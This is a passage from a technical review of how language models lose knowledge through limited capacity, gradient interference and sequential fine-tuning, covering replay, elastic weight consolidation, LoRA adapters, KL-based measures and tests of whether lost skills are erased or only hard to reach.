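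The theory also predicts how often a fact must appear before a model of a given size learns it. Gu and colleagues tested this with biographies that appeared at different frequencies. The required frequency was inversely proportional to the model's size raised to the power of 1.15, close to the predicted exponent of 1.28, so doubling the model's size cut the required frequency by slightly more than half.

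Adding more facts at a fixed ratio makes each fact rarer, which can also push facts below the threshold. Models with 410 million parameters, trained at r = 0.2, recalled about 40% of facts when the data covered 720,000 people, but only 1.2% with 800,000 people.

The sudden drop depends on all the facts being equally common, so that they cross the threshold together. Real facts vary in frequency, and Gu and colleagues expect less obvious jumps in mixed datasets. Dai and Zheng (2026) model this case in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*. They assume that subjects such as code and mathematics share their most common skills, such as basic grammar and logic, but have separate rare ones. Changing the mixture then moves capacity between the rare skills of different subjects and leaves the shared skills mostly intact. Their formulas predicted the losses of trained models more accurately than earlier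 formulas did. If they are right, reducing the share of code in the training data should make a model lose knowledge of uncommon libraries well before basic syntax.

In practice, training does not always find the best allocation of capacity. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes small models that learned to translate between two presentations of the same material but still used separate capacity for each. Capacity seemed to go to the data with the most recognisable structure, rather than in proportion to frequency or loss. Frequency alone therefore does not reliably predict what a model will drop.

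### Languages that share a model

A model of fixed size can get worse at each language as more languages share it. Researchers call this the "curse of multilinguality", and it is a form of negative transfer.

Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied it in 774 training runs, with models of up to 8 billion parameters. Loss on each language rose with the number of languages, but less so in larger models. They fitted this formula, where K is the number of languages, N the number of parameters and D the amount of text per language:

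loss = L + A × K^0.11 / N^α + B × K^−0.04 / D^β

L is the loss that remains however large the model and its dataset become, and A, B, α and β are positive constants. The exponent 0.11 means that each added language requires somewhat more capacity, while −0.04 means that the model needs slightly less text in each language, because learning one language helps with others. A developer who wanted to quadruple the number of languages without raising the loss would need a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much text in total, or 32% less per language.

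These figures are averages, and some languages lose more than others. *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) examines models that use only some of their parameters for each token. When the number of languages rose from 50 to 200, restoring the average loss took about 1.9 times as much computation, but preserving performance on every original language took about 2.3 times as much. A developer who stopped at 1.9 times would report no average decline, even though the model had become worse for speakers of some languages.

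Researchers disagree about how much of the decline comes from capacity. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) raised the number of languages from 25 to 400 in models with 3 billion parameters and concluded that the problem is a "curse of capacity", made worse by poor data, rather than the number of languages itself. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the space a model uses to represent meanings needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 25 languages to 400 requires less than twice the space. The proof does not cover the facts and vocabulary that a model must store for each language, and the paper still found a decline in practice, which varied with the data, the amount of computation and the evaluation method.

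### Skills that help and harm each other

Joint training on several skills has mixed results. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a copy of Qwen3-4B (4 billion parameters) trained by reinforcement learning on four subjects at once did worse than copies trained on one subject each. The gap was clear in mathematics, chat and following instructions, and smaller in code. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) found a net benefit on 30 competition mathematics problems. The jointly trained model outperformed a model trained only on mathematics on 16 problems, did worse on 11 and matched it on 3.

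Training that improves one skill can worsen another. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reports that adding puzzles to mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 47.48 to 49.72, but the model trained on both scored lower on code than models trained on either alone.

A shortage of capacity cannot easily explain all of these losses. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on mathematics before science helped scientific reasoning, while training on it after science lowered the score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The model has the same capacity and the same subjects to learn in either order. Gradient interference, described in the previous section, does depend on order, because each update starts from the weights left by earlier updates.

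Most of these studies compare models trained in different ways, so they show missed gains rather than a loss over time. *HUMAID-NER* (2026) recorded a decline within one run. Its model learned to classify tweets about disasters and to pick out the names in them. The classification score peaked at 0.748 after three passes through the data and fell to 0.734 after fifteen, although the training losses for both tasks kept falling. The paper attributes the decline to gradients from the name-finding task but does not test those gradients directly. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model fits its training examples too closely, could produce the same pattern. Training a model on classification alone for just as long would help separate the two explanations.

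### From the best allocation to a learning system

The knapsack account describes where a fully trained model should end up, but a system already in use starts with weights that contain the old facts. If its developer reduces those facts' share of the data, the best allocation may exclude them, but that does not establish whether or how quickly gradient steps will remove them. In the example with one weight, the loss has a single lowest point and training moves straight towards it, which is not guaranteed in a large network.

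Gu and colleagues continued training existing models to add facts, but did not test whether reducing r would remove them. They took a partly trained Pythia model with 1 billion parameters and trained it further on general text mixed with biographies of 2.56 million people. At r = 0.2, after 64 billion tokens, the model recalled only 0.4% of the facts, and its average score on five general tests had fallen from 60.2 to 58.2. With half as many people and the same ratio, it recalled 33% and scored 58.7 on the general tests.

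The first model lost general ability without learning the biographical facts, so storing those facts cannot have displaced that ability. Gu and colleagues compared the model with the original checkpoint rather than with a copy trained further on general text alone, so some of the loss may come simply from restarting training.

Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested the role of capacity more directly. They trained models with 6 million parameters that had already learned English on Spanish. To protect the English, they penalized the KL divergence between the old and new models' predictions on text generated by the old model. A model originally trained on 20 tokens per parameter learned Spanish without getting worse at English. A model originally trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could learn Spanish only by losing English, and a stronger penalty protected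 its English but reduced how much Spanish it learned.

The lightly trained model had also learned less English, so it had less to forget. To control for this, Marek and colleagues compared models of different sizes after training them to the same loss on the original text. The larger models, which presumably had more spare capacity, forgot less. This is the best evidence that limited capacity can force a model to decline as it adapts. But most of the models had no more than 46 million parameters, and the researchers inferred spare capacity from model size and training history instead of measuring it.

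Their results also show that without a strong penalty, even models with spare capacity forgot a great deal, and that the penalty made more difference than size. In *On Understanding of the Dynamics of Model Capacity in Continual Learning* (2025), models with 8 million and 134 million parameters also kept forgetting as they trained on encyclopedia text, code, scientific papers and books in turn, even with replay, though the larger one forgot less. Models of the same sizes that trained on all four sources together did better, so limited capacity alone does not explain the forgetting.

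An overfull model can also lose stored facts for reasons unrelated to competition for space. In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) trained models whose internal weights could take only three values, using more biographical facts than the models could hold. A model with 25 million parameters ended up with 9% of the knowledge of an otherwise identical model with ordinary weights. With about a third as many people to learn, it kept 49%. Measurements during training showed that the model had first acquired much of the knowledge and then lost it, which suggests a cause other than competition for space, even though the final results resemble it.

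The collapse depended on the learning rate. Four runs that kept the rate at its highest value did not collapse, although they had just as many facts to learn. When Paudel and Sheshappanavar held already trained models at certain lower rates, all eight runs collapsed. In the checkpoints they examined in detail, all of the increase in error came from predictions of the month of birth. They therefore attribute the collapse to unstable training.

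### When there is room to spare

Competition for capacity matters little if a model can hold both the old and the new material. In the knapsack example, suppose that all the facts together need only five units. With r = 0.2, a model with 20 units then stores all of them, because a fourteenth unit of web text would save less than a unit of facts. A further fall in r could still displace the facts, so whether the model keeps them depends on both its size and the data mixture.

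In *The Data Efficiency Frontier of Financial Foundation Models* (2025), models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters were trained further on 400 million tokens of company filings to the US financial regulator. Their loss on financial text fell, while their loss on general text changed by no more than measurement noise. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low to moderate forgetting after continued pre-training on specialised text.

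Many updates need little of a model's capacity. At roughly 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters can store 14 billion bits. If a company adds 10,000 facts of 50 bits each, they take up 500,000 bits, or less than 0.004% of the total. Even if the model is already full, storing them optimally would displace only the 500,000 least useful bits. A large drop in ability after such an update must therefore have another cause, most likely interference.

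*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports that a model trained on twenty facts, one after another, could no longer answer questions about some of the earlier ones. For facts where the model got every question wrong, 69% of the wrong answers contained material from a fact added later. Twenty facts are very unlikely to exhaust a language model's capacity, and the wrong answers suggest that later facts interfered with earlier ones.

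Developers can also add capacity with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra parameters that they train while the original weights stay fixed. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) measured at least 2 bits per adapter parameter on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, so an adapter with 10 million parameters could hold about 400,000 facts of 50 bits each. But the adapter still changes the model's answers to old questions while it is switched on. When Marek and colleagues trained a general model on mathematical text, the version with an adapter learned less and forgot more than the version with ordinary fine-tuning.

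Small models that are trained for a very long time are the most likely to run out of capacity. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter, because small models are cheaper to run. That is more than three times the ratio at which their own model could no longer learn Spanish without losing English.

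## Experiments that teach tasks one after another

The most direct way to study forgetting is to train a network on one task, train it on a second task alone, and then retest it on the first. Researchers have run this experiment since 1989. Small early networks lost almost everything they had learned. Language models usually lose much less, though the amount depends heavily on the new data and the training method.

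### The first networks that forgot

In 1989 the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems that involved the number 1, such as 1 + 1 and 9 + 1, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on 17 addition problems that involved the number 2. After one round of this training, the network could no longer answer the first set properly. Its answers got worse even on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, which were in both sets.

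McCloskey and Cohen's second experiment copied a study of human memory. The network learned a list of responses to a set of cues, then a second list of different responses to the same cues. A marker in the input showed which list applied. People could still recall half of the first list after a certain amount of training on the second, but the network could recall almost none of it after the same amount. When they mixed the two lists, the network learned both, so it had enough capacity. Adding units, changing the learning rate and training longer on the first list did not prevent the forgetting.

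In 1990, Roger Ratcliff reported similar losses in networks that learned to recognise patterns. One round of training on new patterns was enough to damage the networks' memory of well-learned ones. The networks also became worse at telling studied patterns from unseen ones.

These networks started with random weights and learned only a few dozen items. In 1993 Ken McRae and Amy Hetherington showed that pre-training a network on structured material reduces interference, because new items tend to fit regularities the network has already learned. Every modern language model is pre-trained in this way on a far larger scale, so the results from 1989 are a poor guide to how much it will forget.

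### Elastic weight consolidation

James Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed an influential remedy, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), in 2017. It adds a penalty for moving the weights that matter most to the old task:

training loss = loss on the new task + (λ/2) × Σ Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here wᵢ* is the value of weight i after the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much the model's outputs on the old task depend on that weight. It is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of those outputs.

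EWC solves the earlier two-weight problem, where training on the new example moved the weights from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5). The old example has the input (1, 0), so only the first weight affects its answer, and F is 1 for the first weight and 0 for the second. The second weight can therefore move freely, and training reaches (1, −1), which fits both examples.

A plain penalty gives every weight the same importance. *When Synthetic Data Hurts* (2026), a paper on retrieving skills for AI agents, describes EWC as an extension of this method. In the example, a plain penalty with λ = 2 leads to the weights (0.75, −0.25). The model then outputs 0.75 on the old example, where the correct answer is 1, and 0.5 on the new one, where the correct answer is 0. It forgets less than it would without a penalty, but it also learns less.

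EWC loses its advantage when the old task depends on combinations of weights. If the old input had been (1, 1), both weights would have had the same importance, and EWC would have acted like the plain penalty. It would have penalized raising one weight and lowering the other by the same amount, even though this would have left the old answer unchanged. EWC also needs data from the old task to calculate F, and a company that adapts someone else's language model rarely has the original training data.

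### Answers lost and answers gained

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* compares almost 30 trained models with the checkpoints they started from, on 12 public benchmarks. It counts answers that went from right to wrong separately from those that went from wrong to right. A model can answer 70 of 100 questions correctly both before and after training even if it has lost 12 correct answers and gained 12 others.

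Some of these switches come from lucky guesses. For questions with k options, the paper estimates the share of answers lost by chance as:

chance losses = (1 − accuracy before)/(k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options, this gives 0.1 × 0.3 = 3% in the example, so 9 of the 12 lost answers count as forgetting. The formula assumes that a model either always answers a question correctly or guesses evenly among the options, so it does not remove switches on questions that the model usually but not always gets right.

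The losses varied by training stage. In the table, a base model has only been pre-trained, and instruction tuning is fine-tuning on examples of how to follow requests.

| Training stage | Answers lost | Answers gained |
|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training on code or mathematics | Low to moderate, higher for mathematics | Few |
| Instruction tuning | Low to moderate, highest in culture and general knowledge | Moderate, mainly in mathematics |
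| Reasoning training of a base model | Mostly low, but high in culture | Moderate to high, mainly in mathematics and logic |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, little data | Low | Few |
| Reasoning training of an instruction-tuned model, much data | Low to high | Few to moderate |

The largest losses came from extensive training on narrow data. The OpenCodeReasoner models, which were trained on programming problems, got many questions wrong that they had answered correctly before, and they gained few new correct answers. The OpenThinker models were trained on a broader mixture and lost fewer correct answers.

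Part of the loss was in the models' ability to follow instructions, rather than in their knowledge. Some models trained on code put their answers inside a program when the test required a single letter. Models specialised in code seemed to have forgotten a great deal when the prompt contained only the question, but much less when it also included worked examples.

### Reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning

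*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting* groups reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce answers supplied from outside, because the capability losses looked similar. But its models came from different developers and were trained on different data, so it could not isolate the effect of the method. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained copies of the same model on the same prompts with each method. Their reinforcement learning was on-policy, meaning the model trained on its own current outputs, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

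Researchers used reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning to teach a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, each in separate runs, and to teach a robot-control model to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at equal performance on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on older tests almost unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning lowered them substantially, most of all when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with large losses on the older tests.

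The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, measured on inputs from the new task:

KL = Σ p_old × ln(p_old / p_new), summed over the possible outputs

To find out why, Shenfeld and his co-authors trained a small network to tell whether a handwritten digit was even or odd. For an even digit, any even number counted as a correct answer, so many different sets of probabilities were equally accurate. The table gives an invented example for a picture of a 4.

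| Answer | Original model | Trained to a nearby solution | Trained to always answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.98 |
| 4 (correct) | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| 7 (wrong) | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| KL from the original | – | 0.78 | 3.25 |

Both trained models are right 99% of the time, but the second has moved much further from the original. Reinforcement learning tends to find the solution closer to the original, because it samples answers the model already gives and makes the correct ones more probable. Supervised fine-tuning moves the model towards whatever answers the data contain, even if the model was unlikely to give them before.

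The small network had also learned to classify pictures of clothing, which served as the old task. KL explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in the small network and 71% in the language models. The size of the weight change explained only 34% to 58% in the small network, even with the Fisher weighting that EWC uses.

Another test suggests that forgetting depends on the distance from the original model, rather than on something peculiar to reinforcement learning. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to the original. Supervised fine-tuning on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning converges to the fully correct model closest to the original. The proof uses KL in the opposite direction, which predicted forgetting almost as well. It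 also assumes that a blend of any two possible models is itself possible, which may not be true of neural networks.

### Why training on a model's own answers helps

*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. For two of the models, the table shows the gain on the new task and the average loss on other tasks, both in percentage points. A negative loss means the model improved slightly.

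| Model and new task | Fine-tuning: gain | Fine-tuning: loss elsewhere | Reinforcement learning: gain | Reinforcement learning: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, general knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, following instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
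| Qwen 7B, general knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, arithmetic puzzles | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

These results contradict the common intuition that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Both methods can be understood as reducing the KL divergence between the model and an ideal model, but in opposite directions. Supervised fine-tuning reduces the forward KL, which is high when the model gives little probability to something the ideal model would produce. Reinforcement learning reduces the reverse KL, which is high when the model produces things the ideal model would not. Reducing forward KL should therefore make a model cover every kind of good answer, old and new, while reducing reverse KL should allow it to concentrate on one kind and abandon the rest.

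Chen and colleagues tested the reasoning in a simulation where the ideal model consisted of two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the trained model was a single bell curve, it forgot less under forward KL than under reverse KL, as expected. By the time the model's overlap with the new curve had risen by 0.9, its overlap with the old curve had fallen by 0.64 under forward KL and by 0.70 under reverse KL.

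The result reversed when the trained model had two bell curves, one of which already covered the old knowledge. For the same gain, forward KL reduced the overlap with the old curve by 0.12, while reverse KL left it largely intact. Forward KL used data only from the new task, so training shifted probability away from the old curve. Reverse KL used samples from the model itself, and the spare curve could move to the new task without disturbing the old one. Chen and colleagues argue that a pre-trained language model is more like the model with two curves. The simulation makes their explanation plausible, but a language model's outputs are far more complicated than two bell curves.

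Experiments on the language models also suggested that training on on-policy data, meaning answers the model itself generates, reduces forgetting. Many reinforcement learning methods penalize moving away from the starting model, but removing this penalty made little difference, except when Llama models learned to follow instructions. A simpler algorithm usually learned less but also forgot little. Shenfeld and colleagues likewise found that forgetting depended on whether the model trained on its own answers, not on whether it learned from wrong ones.

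Training on a model's own answers limits forgetting only if the answers are fairly recent. Fine-tuning on correct answers that the model had produced before training still caused severe forgetting, while fine-tuning on new answers generated at the start of each pass through the data caused little or none. This takes less computation than full reinforcement learning, which generates answers at every step. However, Chen and colleagues report that KL divergence from the starting model did not always predict forgetting, so the rule from *RL's Razor* may not be general. Even when a model forgets little about other tasks, its performance on the trained task may still decline if reinforcement learning continues for long enough.

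### Where forgetting sits in the network

*A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced much of the forgetting to the output embeddings of tokens that are rare in the new data. A token's output embedding is its row of weights in the last layer of a language model. The model multiplies each row by its internal state to score the token, then converts the scores into probabilities.

Researchers trained models on Korean text and froze one group of weights at a time. Freezing the output embeddings with the smallest gradients removed 31% to 51% of the forgetting in five settings, without reducing how much Korean the models learned. Freezing the input embeddings with equally small gradients made almost no difference. Most of the new learning took place in the layers between the input and output embeddings.

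This happens because training makes incorrect tokens less likely. If the model gives such a token probability p and its internal state is h, the gradient for the token's row of the output matrix is p × h. Each step on Korean text therefore makes English tokens slightly less likely. The changes are tiny, but most point in the same direction, and the new data contain few examples that would reverse them.

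The usual training algorithm, Adam, makes these changes much larger:

step = learning rate × average gradient / (typical gradient size + ε)

Dividing a gradient by its typical size makes the step for a small, steady gradient almost as large as the step for a large one. The constant ε is normally so small that it does little but prevent division by zero. With a steady gradient of 5 × 10⁻⁸, the step is 83% of the learning rate at the default ε of 10⁻⁸, but only 0.05% if ε is 10⁻⁴.

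Han and colleagues raised ε to 10⁻⁴ in the output layer only. In seven stable settings, with models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters, this reduced forgetting by 39.4% to 67.9%, and on average the models learned Korean at least as well as without the change. An eighth model, with 160 million parameters, collapsed at its usual learning rate. The benefit was unreliable in the 410-million-parameter model. Over six runs instead of three, its forgetting fell by an average of 32.7%, and it learned 7% less Korean than without the change.

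The change to ε mainly helps when the new data use a different vocabulary. When Han and colleagues trained three models on English instructions, the change removed only 6% to 15% of the forgetting, which in this case came mostly from the middle layers. The change has to be in place during training, since editing the affected rows afterwards recovered less than 5% of the loss.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models*, also found that much of the apparent forgetting arises at the output. They taught models a series of classification tasks. Many models appeared to have forgotten the early tasks badly when tested with their own output layers. But a new classifier, trained on the models' internal states, did almost as well on those tasks at the end of the series as it had just after the models learned them.

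### Model size

Larger models lost fewer answers in most of the comparisons in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting*. But the paper cites an earlier study by Luo and colleagues in which forgetting increased with model size from 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The Korean experiments show why the effect of model size is hard to isolate. After 40 million tokens of Korean, the loss on old text had risen by 0.66 in a model with 410 million parameters, 0.47 in one with 1.4 billion and 0.10 in one with 12 billion. However, the largest model was trained at a lower learning rate and saw far less new text in proportion to its size. When Han and colleagues trained it for longer in a separate run, at an even lower rate, its forgetting grew from 0.044 at 40 million tokens to 0.076 at 160 million.

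Larger models may therefore only forget more slowly. The experiments described in the previous section are better evidence that size itself helps, because Marek and colleagues compared models that had reached the same loss before the new training began.

### Similar tasks can help or interfere

The earlier interference formula implies that training on one task affects another when their gradients overlap. In the example with two weights, the new input (1, 1) partly overlapped with the old input (1, 0), and the old answer dropped from 1 to 0.5. If the new input had been (0, 1), training would have changed only the second weight, and the old answer would have stayed the same. If the new task had required the answer 0 for the old input, the old answer would have dropped to 0.

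Similarity therefore does the most harm when the same input needs a different answer, as in McCloskey and Cohen's lists. It can help when the answers agree. In the example, if the correct answer for (1, 1) were 1, the model would already output it.

For language models, Han and colleagues measured one aspect of similarity, the share of tokens in the old text that were rare in the new data. This share was 34% for mathematics, 56% for code and 63% for Korean. In the 410-million-parameter model, the loss on old text rose by 0.04, 0.08 and 0.66 respectively, although some of the jump for Korean came from a higher learning rate. The increases followed the same order in two other models. The measure was much less useful for comparing models, and it reflects shared vocabulary rather than shared skills.

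### What replay saves

*UniMem* (2026) describes a simple version of replay that replaces 10% of the examples in each new block of tasks with examples from earlier blocks. In a block of 1,000 examples, the model sees 900 new ones and 100 old ones. The developer has to store the old examples and either give up some new ones or pay for more training.

A small amount of replay can substantially reduce forgetting. In two of Han and colleagues' models, replacing 1% of the new data with old text reduced forgetting by 28% and 38%. When they also raised ε, the reductions were 80% and 74%.

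Lu, He and colleagues (2026), in *MSSR*, trained models on 11 tasks in sequence, using the same number of training steps with and without replay. Their own method replays an example more often if the model does badly on it or has not seen it recently, and gradually lengthens the gaps between replays. The table shows the final accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on four of the tasks.

| Task | No replay | Replay at fixed intervals | MSSR |
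|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 62.2% | 76.4% | 78.1% |
| School mathematics | 54.0% | 70.6% | 74.8% |
| Competition mathematics, easiest level | 87.3% | 84.1% | 86.4% |
| Competition mathematics, hardest level | 37.6% | 38.3% | 39.8% |

Replay helped most on tasks from early in the sequence. It slightly lowered the score on the easiest competition problems, perhaps because the model later trained on harder problems of the same kind, which made replay unnecessary. Replay at fixed intervals also lowered a Llama model's score on one early task, news topics, from 78.1% to 76.8%. MSSR took about 5% more time than fixed replay.

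Developers who lack the original training data need a substitute. In *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ding and Wang (2025) trained a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on medical questions mixed with general examples. When the general examples came from eight public datasets, the model's average score on general tests fell from 39.0 to between 35.9 and 38.8.

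They then had the model write the general examples itself. They gave it only the marker that opens a user's turn, and it continued with a plausible request. For the reply, they used the best of nine answers from three models. With these examples, the average score was 39.2. This protection required a lot of extra data, with general examples making up 83% of the training set. Ding and Wang did not train a model on medical questions alone, so their results show which substitute works best but not how much forgetting replay prevented.

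### What penalties and adapters cost

Penalties do not require the developer to keep old examples, but they can block new learning. Han and colleagues compared several methods on a 500-million-parameter Qwen model that learned Korean without replay. They left out EWC because calculating its importance weights requires the original data.

| Method | Forgetting removed | Change in new learning |
|---|---|---|
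| Higher ε in the output layer | 69.5% | +0.4% |
| Plain weight penalty, weak | 11.2% | −1.3% |
| Plain weight penalty, medium | 29.3% | −4.4% |
| Plain weight penalty, strong | 64.3% | −15.4% |
| KL penalty, weakest of three | 96.5% | −95.3% |
| Much lower learning rate | 98.8% | −53.8% |
| LoRA adapter | 12.0% | −27.1% |

The KL penalty prevented nearly all forgetting because it kept the model from learning almost anything new. All three penalty strengths tested may have been too high. The lower learning rate had a similar problem, since a model that barely changes is unlikely to forget or learn much.

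LoRA, the adapter method described earlier, restricts the form of the update. For a layer with 4,096 × 4,096 weights, it can train one table of 4,096 × 16 numbers and another of 16 × 4,096, and add their product to the original weights. This trains about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Removing the adapter restores the original model exactly.

In the Korean experiment, much of LoRA's protection against forgetting came from leaving the output layer frozen. When Han and colleagues trained that layer at the adapter's high learning rate, forgetting increased 23-fold. Raising ε in the output layer removed 91% of that forgetting. They tested only one adapter size, so a larger adapter might learn more.

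Some methods combine these approaches. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses replay of examples that the model generates, along with penalties on changes to its outputs and to important weights. It also describes a variant of LoRA that gives each task its own directions in which to change the weights and discourages overlap with those of earlier tasks.

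### How task sequences differ from real use

In most of these experiments, the training program receives a signal when one task ends and the next begins. EWC then records the old weights and their importance, and many replay methods add the finished task to their store. A deployed assistant may receive legal questions, code and small talk within the same hour, and its users' needs may shift gradually. Without a clear boundary, the developer has to decide which version of the model to protect.

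The sequences are also short. Kim and colleagues used 5 to 15 tasks, and Lu and colleagues used 3 or 11. A system that updates every day would go through 365 rounds in a year, and small losses could accumulate. If each round removed 0.1% of the remaining performance on an old task, the total loss would be only about 1% after ten rounds but about 31% after a year.

An experiment that never returns to an old task can exaggerate forgetting. In real use, familiar requests keep coming back, so a system that learns from them gets some unplanned replay. This protects common abilities better than rare ones, such as handling an emergency that occurs once a year.

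Finally, the experimenters know which old abilities to test. The developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything it can do, and may not notice a loss until a user complains. That makes Shenfeld and colleagues' measure attractive, since a developer can calculate KL from the new task alone. A high value would be a sign that some ability may have suffered, but the developer would need other tests to find out which.

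## Tests of whether a lost ability is erased or only out of reach

When new training lowers a model's score on an old task, the model may have lost the skill behind the task, or it may still have the skill and fail to use it. If no other skill can produce the right answer, accuracy is a product of two factors:

accuracy = probability of using the right skill × probability that the skill gives the right answer

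Suppose a model uses a skill on 95% of the problems that need it and succeeds on 90% of those, so it solves 85.5% overall. Accuracy drops to about 9% if new training cuts either the first rate to 10% or the second to 9.5%. If the first rate fell, the skill is intact but out of reach, and a prompt that made the model use it as often as before would bring accuracy back to 85.5%. If the second rate fell, the same prompt would change nothing, because the model still uses the skill as often as before but the skill is mostly gone. A model can also suffer both kinds of loss at once.

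### Mistaking one task for another

A language model has to infer from the prompt what kind of task it faces. In 2024 Kotha and colleagues proposed that fine-tuning biases this inference towards the new tasks and leaves the old skills in place. According to *Unveiling and Addressing Pseudo Forgetting in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the support for this "task inference" hypothesis came from synthetic data and small versions of the transformer, the type of network that most language models use. Sun, Yang and colleagues looked for the same effect in larger models. One of their models learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then learned other tasks. Given a sentence pair that it had once correctly labelled "entailment", it now answered "Health and Wellness", a topic label from a later task.

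In *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024) tried to separate knowledge from the ability to follow instructions. They fine-tuned a Llama 2 chat model with 7 billion parameters on six tasks in turn and tested its general knowledge in two forms. In the plain form, the model passed if it gave the highest probability to the right completion, such as "Tokyo" after a phrase about the capital of Japan. In the instruction form, it had to pick the right option from a list. After the six tasks, average accuracy had fallen by 10.24 points in the instruction form and risen by 1.93 points in the plain form.

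The knowledge therefore seems to have survived. But Sun and colleagues object that the training used instructions while the knowledge test used text completion, which weakens the comparison. The model might have lost a real skill that text completion does not require, such as weighing several options against each other.

Jiang and colleagues also averaged the activity of ten components of the network over many examples of a task to get a vector that represents the instruction. Adding this vector to the model's internal activity raised its accuracy on a set of common-sense questions from 24% to 68%. They report that adding it after fine-tuning can restore a lost ability to follow the instruction. An average over many examples is unlikely to contain the answer to any particular question, so the vector probably helped the model use knowledge it already had.

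### Changing the prompt

The simplest test is to reword the question or add a few worked examples to the prompt. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, this made the apparent forgetting of code models much smaller. Without examples, such a model might answer a question about the US president and then continue with program code, which made the answer hard to extract. The paper therefore warns that its measure of forgetting may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

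If examples in the prompt do not help, the skill may still be there, because new training can damage the ability to learn from examples. In *Unlocking the Power of Function Vectors for Characterizing and Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained four models on three sequences of tasks each, then gave them four general tests, with no examples and with five. In all twelve cases, the score fell more with examples than without. The table shows the average scores of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters before and after a sequence of classification tasks.

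| | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.2 | 46.6 |
| After training | 37.7 | 27.0 |

Examples raised the original model's score by about 4 points but lowered the trained model's score by about 11. In the 2024 experiment, scores were also lower with examples than without, by almost 15 points.

Some lost abilities returned without deliberate repair. In another sequence of tasks, the same Llama 2 model's score for counting objects fell to 67% of its original value after the second task, then rose to 122% two tasks later. The skill was probably not erased, unless the later tasks happened to teach it again.

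Sun and colleagues tested a stronger hint by giving models the opening part of a correct explanation and letting them continue. To return reliably to their old scores on two language tasks, a model with 0.5 billion parameters needed 80% of the explanation, and one with 13 billion needed 40%. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that hints that long can give away the solution. They found that only the first 20% could be shown without this risk, and with that much the larger models recovered only partly.

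The researchers then had a program search for a meaningless string of text to add to each question that would make the model more likely to produce a chosen output, either the right answer or the first fifth of a suitable explanation. The strings restored more than 90% of the forgotten answers in samples of 100 per task. However, the search relied on knowing what the model should produce for each question, and the tasks had only two or three possible answers. A program that can find a string leading to "entailment" might find one leading to "contradiction" just as easily. The result would be more convincing if one string worked on many new questions, or if the search failed on questions that the model had never been able to answer.

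*Real Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2025) argues that a model's adjustment to a task mainly affects the first few tokens of its answer, which may explain why short hints work. If new training disturbs only those tokens, the model starts badly and continues in the same direction, even though it could have completed a good start correctly.

### Reading internal activations

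A network's activations are the values its units take while it processes an input. To test whether these values still contain the information needed for an old task, researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the right answers from them. Kim and colleagues used this test in the work described earlier, and their new classifiers recovered most of the accuracy that the models' own output layers had lost.

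The probe learns from labelled examples, so it may succeed by using general features that the model acquired in pre-training. Researchers therefore also need to train a probe on the model from before it learned the task. Suppose probes score 85% before the model learns the task, 88% just after, and 86% after several more tasks. Training on the task added only 3 points, and the model has since lost 2 of them. Without the 85% baseline, the fall from 88% to 86% would look like almost perfect retention.

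### Retraining on some facts and testing others

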